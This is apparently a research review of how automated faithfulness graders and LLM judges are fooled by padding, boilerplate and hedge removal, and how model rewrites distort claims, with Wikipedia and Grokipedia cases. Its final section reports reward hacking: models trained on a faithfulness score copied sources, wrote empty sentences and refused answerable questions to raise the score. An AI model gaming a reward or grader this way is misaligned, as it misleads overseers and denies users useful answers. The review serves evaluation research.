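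The researchers first trained a small neural network to see how well surface features alone, such as word overlap, could predict human judgements of faithfulness. A summary counted as easy if the network classified it correctly with high confidence and hard if the network was confidently wrong. All six graders did much worse on the hard summaries than on the easy ones. A grader's average accuracy can therefore depend a lot on how many of the benchmark's examples are easy.

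The main test used faulty summaries that human annotators had corrected with minimal edits. GPT-4 then wrote rewordings that should have kept the facts the same, such as paraphrases and simplifications. QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve when an annotator corrected an error. SummaC-Conv, UniEval and AlignScore were overly sensitive to harmless changes, and some graders' scores changed more after a rewording than after a correction. Only GPT-4o-mini consistently scored the corrected summaries higher while keeping its scores fairly steady under rewording.

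MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to sentences that restated a fact using a negation. For example, a writer who "mistakenly believed" that a test was on a certain day also "did not realize" that it was on a different one. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) found the same problem in graders for long documents, using science-fiction stories, court judgments and computer-science papers. Scores from a newer, larger version of MiniCheck barely changed after most rewordings, but it still handled equivalent negations poorly, especially in the court judgments. AlignScore's scores fell sharply when the researchers paraphrased or shortened legal summaries. Selecting edits by such a grader's scores would discard sound edits that depart from the source's wording and keep those that copy it.

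Padding can raise a score as well. Ramprasad and Wallace took faulty summaries and appended a random sentence from the source, leaving the error in place. Every grader except QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini gave the padded summaries disproportionately high scores, and in many cases the gain was at least as large as that from correcting the error. Simple averaging produces this effect. A summary with one sentence that scores 1 and one that scores 0 averages 0.5, and adding another sentence that scores 1 raises the average to 0.67.

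The researchers then tried sentences with no factual content. They built a stock phrase from word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries, and wrote another sentence asserting that the summary was faithful. When submitted in place of a summary, these phrases scored more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. When appended to the summaries, they raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a genuine correction. The gains were often larger than the score gap between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller ones. In one hand-picked example, MiniCheck's score for the claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

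GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed. With the other graders, best-of-n will favour any candidate that happens to contain similar boilerplate, even if nobody is trying to trick the grader.

GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge sometimes influenced its scores. Ramprasad and Wallace paired factual claims from Wikipedia with altered versions, and supplied a matching article for each. When the article was accurate, the model scored the altered claim above the factual one in 0.2% of cases. When the article was altered and contradicted what the model knew, the model scored the factual claim above the altered one, which the article supported, in 3.1% of cases.

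That is still a small share, but the errors will cluster in passages where the source disagrees with common knowledge, such as fiction, contested history or a recent correction. Similarly, if the drug in the example were real and later trials had shown it works, a prompted grader might accept "the drug reduced relapses" because it is true, even though the 2019 source doesn't establish it.

The study has some limits. GPT-4 may have introduced a few real errors into its "harmless" rewordings, though Ramprasad and Wallace think this was rare. They tested mainly graders designed for English. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models may not share its robustness or its weakness.

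### The penalty for sounding unsure

A grader might overlook the removal of hedges, or even prefer text without them. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) uses a benchmark called EMBER to test for this preference in LLM judges, which are language models prompted to assess other models' output.

The benchmark contains 2,000 answers to factual questions, written by GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to express confidence, with a phrase such as "I am confident that", or uncertainty, with one such as "I'm not sure, but". Human annotators checked the rewrites. The added words didn't affect whether an answer was correct, and each judge had the question and a reference answer. The table shows what share of GPT-4's 844 correct answers each judge accepted.

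| Judge | Plain answer | With added confidence | With added uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

All of the five judges except GPT-4-turbo marked down answers that expressed uncertainty. GPT-4o also rejected more of the incorrect answers when they sounded unsure, which suggests that it tended to reject hedged answers whether or not they were correct. Most judges also marked down confident phrasing slightly, so they preferred plain statements to ones that expressed either confidence or doubt.

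People didn't share this bias. Nine annotators judged 100 answers, with three annotators per version. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and confident answers and 87.0% for uncertain ones.

The bias was strong enough to reverse a comparison between models. When Llama-3-70B was the judge, it chose GPT-4o's answers over those of GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model, 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added expressions of uncertainty to GPT-4o's answers, the figure fell to 22.8%.

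A faithfulness grader with the same bias would reward an editing model for removing hedges. If half of the candidate edits keep the source's hedge and half drop it, and the grader accepts them at GPT-4o's rates of 73.7% and 92.7% respectively, 56% of the accepted edits will lack the hedge. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate could have a much larger effect. If one candidate in ten drops the hedge and the grader always scores such candidates highest, the top-scoring candidate out of 16 will lack the hedge 81% of the time.

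The benchmark tests whether an answer is correct, so it doesn't show that faithfulness graders behave this way. In the benchmark, "I'm not sure" expresses the writer's own doubt. In a faithfulness check, the hedge is part of the source, so a grader that compares the two texts properly should penalise an edit that drops it. The five judges also date from 2024 or earlier.

### How current judges handle small changes

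*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of newer models. A language model made small edits to scientific sentences so that they claimed more than their evidence allowed, and a model from another family checked that the facts were otherwise the same. Three human annotators then compared the versions without knowing which was the original. The test includes only the 246 edits, out of 288, that most of the annotators said overstated the evidence.

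Seven language models graded how well each sentence matched its evidence. None came from a model family used to write or check the edits. The researchers converted the grades into verdicts using a cut-off, set separately for each model so that at least 90% of harmless edits left the verdict unchanged. They then counted how often a claim-changing edit changed the verdict.

| Edit | Share of edits that changed the verdict |
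|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
| Claim extended to a neighbouring field | 44.5% |
| Conditions of the finding removed | 37.9% |
| Single observation restated as a general fact | 35.8% |
| Wider population | 29.9% |
| Intensifier added, such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | 21.0% |
| Harmless changes to format, style or word order | 5.5% |

Judges missed removed hedges more often than any other change, leaving their verdict the same for 79% of these edits. Human annotators agreed on these edits, so ambiguity is an unlikely explanation. Chen and colleagues also grouped the edits into those that widen a claim's scope and those that assert it more strongly. Judges changed their verdicts for 38.3% of the scope edits and 26.2% of the strength edits. All seven judges did better on scope, though for one the difference was only 0.3 percentage points.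 However, judges caught removed conditions, a strength edit, more often than widened populations, a scope edit.

Judges varied widely in how often they changed their verdict when an edit changed a claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, at 56.1% of these edits, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, at 9.3%. But when Haiku graded the same item again, it gave the same grade only 41% of the time.

The judges behind these figures were mostly small, inexpensive models, and the strongest models of 2026 might do better. Some apparent misses may also be changes that lowered a judge's grade without moving it across the cut-off. However, any changed verdict counts as a success, even one in the wrong direction, so judges may have marked down fewer than 21% of hedge removals. The paper's abstract also includes a claim that asking a model for accuracy affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but the results section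 lists that experiment as not yet run.

Chen and colleagues argue that graders which check only for support will never detect such edits, because they classify both versions as supported. The stronger version should, however, fail the "According to P" test.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) found a similar weakness in a larger model, using two language models to judge whether edits to customer reviews had kept their meaning. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b accepted 58–68% of the edits that changed the strength of a statement. The other judge, a Qwen model, rejected most of these, and at most 18% passed both, so the weakness was mainly in gpt-oss-120b. Small factual changes passed 52–88% of the time, but this is less informative because the rule for accepting edits deliberately tolerated minor changes and some of the planted ones were trivial.

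The nearest evidence on omissions comes from *C2-Faith* (2026), which deleted steps from written chains of reasoning and had three language models score their completeness. All three gave inflated scores. When only a few steps were missing, DeepSeek-V3.1's scores had almost no relation to how much had been deleted. Reasoning chains differ from edited prose, but an edit that drops one date or one speaker is also a small omission from an otherwise complete text. The benchmark also broke causal links within the chains. Few of these errors went undetected by all three judges, and those that did were typically plausible changes of wording, like the causal edit of the drug sentence.

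Judges can also err in the other direction by being too literal. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), a judge scored interpretations of excerpts from qualitative research. It marked down inferences about a speaker's feelings or reasons that human raters accepted, often explaining that the source didn't state them. It gave top marks to some responses that echoed the excerpt's topic but that people considered weak or unsupported. A judge like this would probably accept "the drug reduced relapses", which stays on topic and repeats the source's main words.

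Good style may also help such an edit score well. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of research on language-model judges, reports that the models often conflate separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance. If fluency also affects a judge's faithfulness score, a short, direct sentence has an advantage over one that includes a date, a sample size and "its maker reported".

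## How often do machine edits alter claims, in tests and in published reference works?

In most tests of graders, researchers plant the errors themselves. In practice, the number of errors in the text a grader checks depends on how often language models alter claims when asked for a rewrite, before any grader has chosen among the results. The available tests suggest that models do this often, although these tests measure different things and few count changed claims directly.

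### Changes of certainty

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a rewrite sounds more or less certain than its source. The study used 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The researchers chose half of the radiology sentences for containing a hedge or a similar marker of uncertainty. Five language models rewrote the sentences. Some prompts asked for a paraphrase of either kind of sentence, while others asked for a version of the scientific findings in the style of The New York Times or a simpler version of the radiology sentences for a patient.

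A radiology report described extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone and gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one possible explanation. A paraphrase by Qwen3 8B, a small open model, attributed the space to COPD. A doctor who read only the paraphrase might start treating a disease the radiologist had merely suggested.

To count such changes, the researchers used another language model, gpt-5.4-mini, to compare each rewrite with its source and judge which expressed more certainty. They did not tell the model which text was which, and they ran each comparison twice, with the texts in opposite order. If the model picked a different text each time, the pair counted as a tie. The table shows the share of rewrites that raised or lowered the certainty.

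| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

On the radiology sentences, every model except Llama raised certainty 1.5 to 3 times as often as it lowered it. On the scientific findings, three models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often, while gpt-5.4-nano and Llama were roughly balanced. An imbalance could reflect a heavily hedged set of sources, since hedged sentences have more room to become certain than confident ones do, so Belem and colleagues compared equally large groups of the least and most certain findings. All the models except gpt-5.4-nano raised the certainty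 of 50–75% of the least certain findings but lowered that of only 20–50% of the most certain ones.

The news style worsened the problem, especially for Claude and Gemini. Both tended to open with phrases such as "Researchers have" and to use verbs such as "discovered", which present a tentative result as an established one. When the same judge compared the findings with news reports written by people, it found a change of certainty in 23.9% of cases. That is well below the models' 44–75%, but the comparison is loose because the journalists may have known more about each study and had aims other than rewording one sentence.

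All these percentages include slight shifts, so counting only unmistakable ones would give lower figures. People also often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. When Belem and colleagues had 129 annotators rate 240 pairs of texts, agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator's, so the judge is a fair substitute for one annotator.

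Prompted models often miss removed hedges when they grade faithfulness, but this judge had an easier task. It had to assess only certainty, and its prompt required it to determine how certain each text was before comparing them.

If 40% of edits altered a claim, the filter in the earlier example would have an escape rate of about 12% instead of 2.3%.

### Larger models, repeated rewriting and stricter prompts

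Belem and colleagues also tried larger models on news rewriting and radiology paraphrasing. The table splits the changes by direction.

| Model | Science, news style: raised | Science, news style: lowered | Radiology, paraphrase: raised | Radiology, paraphrase: lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

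Opus 4.7 changed certainty less often than Haiku in news rewriting (55.7% against 74.8%), but almost as often in radiology. GPT-5.4 did no better overall than the much smaller gpt-5.4-nano in news rewriting, and it lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it. The tendency to overstate is therefore common but not universal, and operators can't assume that a bigger model will stop overstating or even err in the same direction.

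A revision loop may pass a text through a model several times. When each model paraphrased its own output over five passes, the scientific findings changed mostly on the first pass and then stayed about the same, but the radiology sentences kept changing. Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one pass and 40% after five, while the share with lowered certainty barely changed. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many uncertainty markers per 100 words as the scientific findings, which may explain the difference, since each pass had more hedges left to weaken.

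Stricter prompts helped only partly. When the researchers told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty, the average share of paraphrases that changed the source's certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, and the share of news versions that did so fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. The instruction about certainty roughly balanced increases and decreases. An operator who monitored only average certainty would therefore see no bias, even though about two in five rewrites still differed from their source in certainty. Making the models always choose the most probable next word, which removes randomness from their output, increased the distortion.

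The problem appears to be smaller in longer texts. In rewrites and summaries of 500 academic abstracts, 15–25% of the claims that could be matched to the original changed in certainty, and increases outnumbered decreases by at least three to one. For whole radiology reports, the share was 2–5%. Belem and colleagues treat these as initial results because they haven't validated the matching procedure against human judgements. The procedure also cannot assess claims that the model left out, since the new text has nothing to match them to.

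### Changes of scope

A summary can keep a finding's certainty and still widen its scope. In a 2025 study, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models produced summaries with broader conclusions than the originals, even when prompted for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26–73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of containing a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for human-written ones.

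Their definition of a generalisation covers changes that look like ordinary summarising, such as moving a result from the past tense to the present or replacing the people studied with a whole category of people. The invented edit "The drug reduces relapses in adults" does both. A short summary can leave out details without broadening the finding, as in "The drug was associated with fewer relapses in one trial."

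Newer models tended to generalise more than older ones in that study, which is a reason not to assume that the problem disappears as models improve. The percentages are a poor guide to any current model, because all ten models have since been replaced or updated.

### Changes to an argument

Copy-editing seems safer than summarising because the editor is supposed to leave the content alone. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each essay came with an expert's written feedback and the student's own revision, which the researchers could compare with a model's revision.

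Three models, gpt-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, received the first drafts and the feedback, with five kinds of instruction: improve the essay generally, make only the necessary corrections, fix only the grammar, finish the essay, or expand it. The researchers then converted every draft and revision into embeddings, the lists of numbers that similarity graders use, and measured how far each revision's embedding was from its draft's.

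The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained none of the human essays. The shifts were largest when the models finished or expanded the essays, but they were still clear when the models were told to fix only the grammar.

When Claude Haiku edited the grammar of one student essay, it reversed the writer's judgement. The student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. The edited version says that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It still concludes that America is not ready, but drops "perhaps" and adds a remark about production costs that isn't in the student's passage. The edit reads smoothly, so someone checking only the grammar could easily approve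 it.

A revision that replaces half the words with synonyms can move a long way in embedding space without altering any claims, so embedding distance doesn't show how many claims changed. Some of the measured shift is certainly style. In general revisions, Claude Haiku replaced far more of the vocabulary than the students did. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 31–56% fewer pronouns and 40–87% more adjectives. Removing pronouns can change the meaning, as when deleting "I think" turns an opinion into a statement of fact, but often it doesn't. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the models frequently changed an essay's conclusion, but they support this with examples, which don't establish how many of the 86 essays were affected.

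The feedback also complicates the results because it covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model told to fix the grammar still had some reason to change the content. This probably isn't the main explanation for the shifts, because they were larger when the models worked without feedback.

### Damage over a series of edits

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) test a model's editing without having to know what the correct edit would have been. They ask the model to make a change and then undo it. If both steps go perfectly, the document returns to its original state, so any difference from the original is an error.

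Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and fiction. In one task, a model splits an organisation's ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. It then receives those files and an instruction to merge them back into one ledger in date order. In symbols, the reconstructed document is

$$\hat{s} = M\big(M(s;\, x^{\rightarrow});\, x^{\leftarrow}\big)$$

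where $s$ is the original document, $M$ is the model, and $x^{\rightarrow}$ and $x^{\leftarrow}$ are the instructions for making the change and undoing it. Each step takes place in a fresh session, so the model can't look back at the original. Since a perfect round trip ends where it started, the researchers could chain ten of them together, for a total of 20 edits.

A separate program for each field compares the result with the original. For a recipe, it extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, and weights them 40%, 40% and 20%. It treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as equal, but heavily penalises a change from 200 g to 800 g. Scores run from 0 to 100. The table shows the three best of the 19 models and the share of their runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

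| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a drop of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |

These three models lost an average of about 25 points over 20 edits, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50. Laban and colleagues describe the 25 points as 25% of the document's content, which is imprecise because the score weights some parts of a document more heavily than others.

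Many round trips did almost no damage, while a few caused losses of 10 to 30 points or more. These large drops accounted for at least 80% of the total loss, so individual documents did not degrade as steadily as the averages suggest. Weak models such as GPT-4o mostly deleted content, which a user might notice because the document gets shorter. For the two Claude models, which were stronger, deletion explained only about a quarter of the loss, and the rest came from content that was still present but wrong.

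Python code was the only one of the 52 fields in which most of the models still scored 98 or more after 20 edits. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 fields. Models did worse on documents in ordinary language. Giving four of the GPT models tools for editing files and running code lowered their final scores by another 6 points on average, even though the tools in principle let them change one line and leave the rest alone.

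The method has several limits:

- It can't tell whether an error arose when the model made the change or when it undid it.
- A model that does only part of the task has less to undo and so gets a flattering score. A check of about 12,400 steps found that models completed only part of the task in roughly one step in six.
- Every edit has to be reversible. Tightening the drug sentence is not, because nobody could recover "212 adults" from the short version. The benchmark therefore excludes most ordinary copy-editing and summarising.
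- The amount of loss depends on the mix of tasks. When the same task repeated ten times in place of a varied series, final scores were around 20 points higher.

DELEGATE-52 also tested graders by checking how well general-purpose measures agreed with its field-specific scores on 9,851 reconstructed documents. GPT-5.4, prompted to rate whether two documents meant the same, agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.634. Many of these cases were easy, because a document that has lost half its length is obviously damaged. Among documents within 20% of the original length, the correlation fell to 0.474. The paper states that such measures capture at most 25% of the variance in its scores, but this applies only to these harder cases, where squaring the correlation gives 22%, compared with 40% for the full sample.

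Disagreement alone doesn't prove that the model judge was wrong, since the field-specific programs can also miss errors. But model judges and embedding measures tended to give high scores to damaged documents that still looked much like the original. A grader with that tendency would miss the errors that strong models make, because those errors leave a document's length and appearance intact.

Scores on this benchmark have risen quickly. GPT-4o's final score was 14.7, and that of GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, was 71.5, so newer models will probably preserve more. But models that get better at preserving facts may not get better at preserving hedges, since the larger models in the study of certainty showed no consistent improvement.

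### Wikipedia's rule and its translations

Outside experiments, the best-documented cases come from encyclopedias. They are evidence of how claims change when people publish machine-written text, and of how hard the changes are to spot. None of them shows that a faithfulness grader caused the changes.

Volunteer editors of English Wikipedia accepted a new guideline on language models on 20 March 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Information Age reports that the vote was 40 to 2. Adair (2026) writes in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that the earlier rule prohibited only generating new articles from scratch. The new guideline also prohibits using a model to rewrite existing articles.

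Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models makes exceptions for translation, which has its own guidance, and for polishing. Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and adopt some of them after human review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. The guideline still advises caution, because models can go beyond the request and "change the meaning of the text" so that the cited sources no longer support it. Information Age quotes a narrower version of the polishing exception, which allows only "basic copyedits".

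The warning describes claim drift almost exactly, but it is a judgement by experienced editors and includes no error rate. Its standard is also whether the edited text is supported, not whether it means the same as the original.

The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit organisation, pays people a monthly stipend to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of language models. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, checked the first few translations on a list and found that some had swapped sources or added unsourced sentences. An article about the 1879 French Senate election had gained paragraphs citing an unrelated source.

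Lebleu took the translations in the order they were listed rather than picking out failures. But a few articles out of more than 1,500 are too few to establish an error rate, and some of the errors may not come from the models. For example, a draft about the La Bourdonnaye family cited a page of a book that doesn't mention the family, but the translation may have copied that citation from the French article.

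Swapped sources are particularly hard for automated checks to catch, because a translated sentence can match the original perfectly while its footnote cites the wrong book. A grader that compares only the prose won't detect the error.

OKA already required its translators to check their work and to accept a model's suggestions only if they didn't change the meaning. After the complaints, it began adding an automated check that uses a second model to flag discrepancies and omissions between the draft and its source. The founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, told 404 Media that early findings suggested the check was highly effective, but gave no figures. The check came after the errors that Lebleu found, so it can't have caused them. It could introduce a new risk if translators simply reword a passage until the second model stops flagging it, although OKA says that human review will continue.

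### Citations that don't support the text

Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia contributors, ran the largest check of machine-written text against cited sources (*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, 2026). It says its programmes bring in about 19% of all new active editors on English Wikipedia. Staff ran all 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text. Pangram flagged 178, none from before ChatGPT launched. About half the staff then spent a month comparing those 178 articles with the sources they cited.

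Wiki Education's staff expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any. More than two thirds failed because they cited real, relevant sources that didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault. Wiki Education says that most of the edits it later removed had looked acceptable at a glance, and that staff discovered the problem only by reading the sources.

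These figures don't measure how often machine edits alter claims. A model presumably drafted most of the text, possibly without being given the cited source, so there may never have been a faithful version to alter. The staff also reviewed only flagged articles. Some articles written entirely by students would surely fail the same check, and without their failure rate for comparison, nobody can say how much of the measured rate is due to the models.

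Light copy-editing could escape this kind of review. Wiki Education found that the smallest corrections from Grammarly, a writing assistant, never triggered the detector, whereas text from its more advanced features did. A model that changed "was associated with" to "reduces" in an otherwise human-written article would leave very little machine text to detect. Detection is useful for finding wholly generated passages, but checking for claim drift requires comparing the text with its source. Wiki Education says in a later post, *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, that staff now remove flagged text from live articles and ask its author to confirm every claim by quoting the passage that supports it.

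### Grokipedia

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, applied machine rewriting on a far larger scale. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compares 883,858 of its articles with the Wikipedia articles of the same name. Of the Grokipedia articles, 56% carried a notice that the content was adapted from Wikipedia. The average similarity to Wikipedia, measured using embeddings of short passages, was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for the rest. Some passages were identical, including a grammatical error in the article on an Indian power station.

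As with the essays, these averages don't show how many claims changed, and a low score doesn't prove that anything went wrong. Grokipedia's articles are often several times longer than Wikipedia's, and Triedman and Mantzarlis give an example in which the rewritten version is more readable. Grokipedia also wasn't necessarily meant to preserve Wikipedia's claims. Musk promoted it as a corrective to what he considers Wikipedia's bias, so some of the changes were probably intended.

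Among articles without the Wikipedia notice, 11.7% cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. PolitiFact also found an entry on the military term "culminating point" that copied Wikipedia's text but cited the wrong chapter of the book in which Carl von Clausewitz introduced the idea.

Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, extracted who does what to whom from the two encyclopedias' articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. They found that this narrative structure was largely the same in both. The differences were in tone, with more language of conflict and moral judgement in Grokipedia's introductions on some topics. This would count as a change of emphasis, a form of drift that leaves each fact unchanged, but the study didn't test factual correctness.

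Hadad and colleagues' figures on how often Grokipedia rewrote articles also rest on the doubtful assumption that every article with the Wikipedia notice is an unchanged copy. According to Triedman and Mantzarlis, those articles carry a public log of the edits that Grok, xAI's language model, made to the Wikipedia text. Small edits to otherwise copied articles are Grokipedia's closest parallel to the drug example, but the study's method doesn't count them. Triedman and Mantzarlis had not collected the logs, and left them for future work.

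Grokipedia uses a language model to decide whether to accept edits that readers propose. The model's criteria may have little to do with faithfulness to a source, so the accepted edits may not show the effects of selecting for it. Hadad and colleagues examined which pages people tried to edit, not whether the accepted edits were accurate. Lawfare reports that Grokipedia appears not to have updated any article or processed any suggested edit since 24 April 2026. If so, any error in an article on that date stayed there for at least three months.

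## What happens when a model is trained on a faithfulness score?

A model trained on a faithfulness score usually makes fewer unsupported statements. But it may not have become better at restating a source, because copying, saying less and declining to answer also raise the score. The most detailed evidence comes from Pham and colleagues, who trained models to answer questions from a few retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences that a version of MiniCheck graded as supported.

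### Why copying raises the score

The study counts a sentence as copied if at least half its words fall in runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages. It calls the remaining sentences authored. Let $\rho$ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied, $s_c$ the share of copied sentences that the grader accepts, and $s_a$ the share of authored sentences that it accepts. The reward is then a weighted average:

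$$R = \rho s_c + (1-\rho)s_a = s_a + \rho(s_c - s_a)$$

If the grader accepts copied sentences more often than authored ones, the bracket is positive, so every sentence the model copies instead of writing raises the reward, even if $s_a$ never changes.

ASQA, one of the study's datasets, consists of factual questions that call for long answers. The study tested Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, on these questions. Before training, the grader rejected 15.3% of the sentences the model wrote in its own words and 4.2% of those it copied. At these rates, an answer with no copying scores 0.847 on average, a half-copied answer 0.903, and a fully copied answer 0.958. The model can therefore raise its score by 0.11 through copying, without getting any better at putting a source into its own words.

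The grader's higher scores for copied sentences are justified. In 131,087 sentences that people had labelled for another dataset, RAGTruth, 12.2% of authored sentences contained errors, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. Training against the grader can therefore cause this distortion even if the grader has no blind spot.

Researchers had noticed the same problem in summarisation. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, sorted a headline dataset into four groups by how much of each headline came from its article, and trained a model on each group. The model trained on the headlines with the least copying took 50% of its words from the article, and people judged 72% of its output faithful. The model trained on the headlines with the most copying took 87% of its words from the article, and people judged 89% of its output faithful.

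These four models provide a baseline for how much copying alone raises faithfulness. Two published methods for improving faithfulness raised the human score from 83.3% to 87.2% and 86.3%, but both also copied more than the standard model. Linear interpolation between the two nearest baseline models gives 87.8% and 87.5% at those levels of copying, so the methods did no better than copying alone would have. Ladhak and colleagues call improvement above this baseline "effective faithfulness".

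Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, varied how much a single model copied by rewarding or penalising runs of copied words as it wrote. With a model trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, people judged 94.8% of the sampled summary sentences accurate when the setting favoured copying, and 76.7% when it strongly discouraged it. Rewording therefore causes errors, at least in models of that generation, but the error rate varies between models. At the same halfway level of rewording, the accuracy estimated from trend lines was 84.4% for this model and 56.7% for one trained on BBC articles.

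### What the trained model did

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B in several ways on the same reward. The table gives the results on ASQA. An "empty" sentence is one that the grader would accept given only the question, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The column gives the share of empty sentences among the supported sentences the model wrote itself. Exact match measures how many of the expected short answers appear in the text.

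| Training | Reward | Words copied | Answer length | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 words | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 words | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 words | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 words | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
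| Direct preference optimisation | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 words | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum but made the answers much less useful, so an operator who watched only the reward would have seen a steady improvement. By the end, 81% of the answers contained no sentence of the model's own.

A held-out grader might not have revealed the problem either. As measured by a different MiniCheck model that was not used in training, support for the authored sentences rose from 82.5% to 96.1%. Those scores may well be accurate, but they cover only the few sentences the model still wrote itself. To notice the problem, the operator would have had to measure length, copying or whether the responses answered the questions.

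Llama-3.1-8B, another open model, scored well in a different way. After training with plain GRPO, its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward was 99.8, while its exact match fell from 35.2% to 0.5%. Only 4.6% of its words were copied, so a check for copying would not have caught the problem.

### Why the penalties didn't work

With the KL penalty, the model copied as much as it did before training, but it refused more than twice as often and its answers became shorter and emptier. One likely explanation is that the original model already refused, copied and wrote empty sentences fairly often, so the penalty for doing any of these a little more is very small. Heavy-tailed errors can't explain the result, because the reward is bounded. The two Llama models, trained with the same penalty, copied more instead.

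The copying penalty subtracts a multiple of the copied share from the reward. Pham and colleagues set the multiple to the gap $s_c - s_a$, measured on the model's own answers to the training questions, which was 0.071 for Qwen3.5-9B. By the formula above, this is just enough to cancel the advantage of copying. The model stopped copying, and then declined to answer almost two thirds of the questions. In one example from another dataset, its response was that the passages did not answer "What is Linux, what does it do, & why is it so popular?", although one of them explains that Linux is an operating system. Across the study, a language model used as a grader classified 47% of the refusals under this penalty as responses to questions that the passages answered at least in part.

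Each penalty was tried at only one strength. Pham and colleagues argue that a stronger KL penalty would shrink both the shortcut and the gain in reward, since the best policy under the penalty still favours whatever raises the reward. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

With direct preference optimisation, the researchers could try to remove copying from the training data. They built pairs of answers that copied almost equally and had nearly the same number of sentences. The trained model still copied more than before, with 44.9% of its words copied. Training it to prefer the better-supported answer was apparently enough to make it rely more on the passages' wording.

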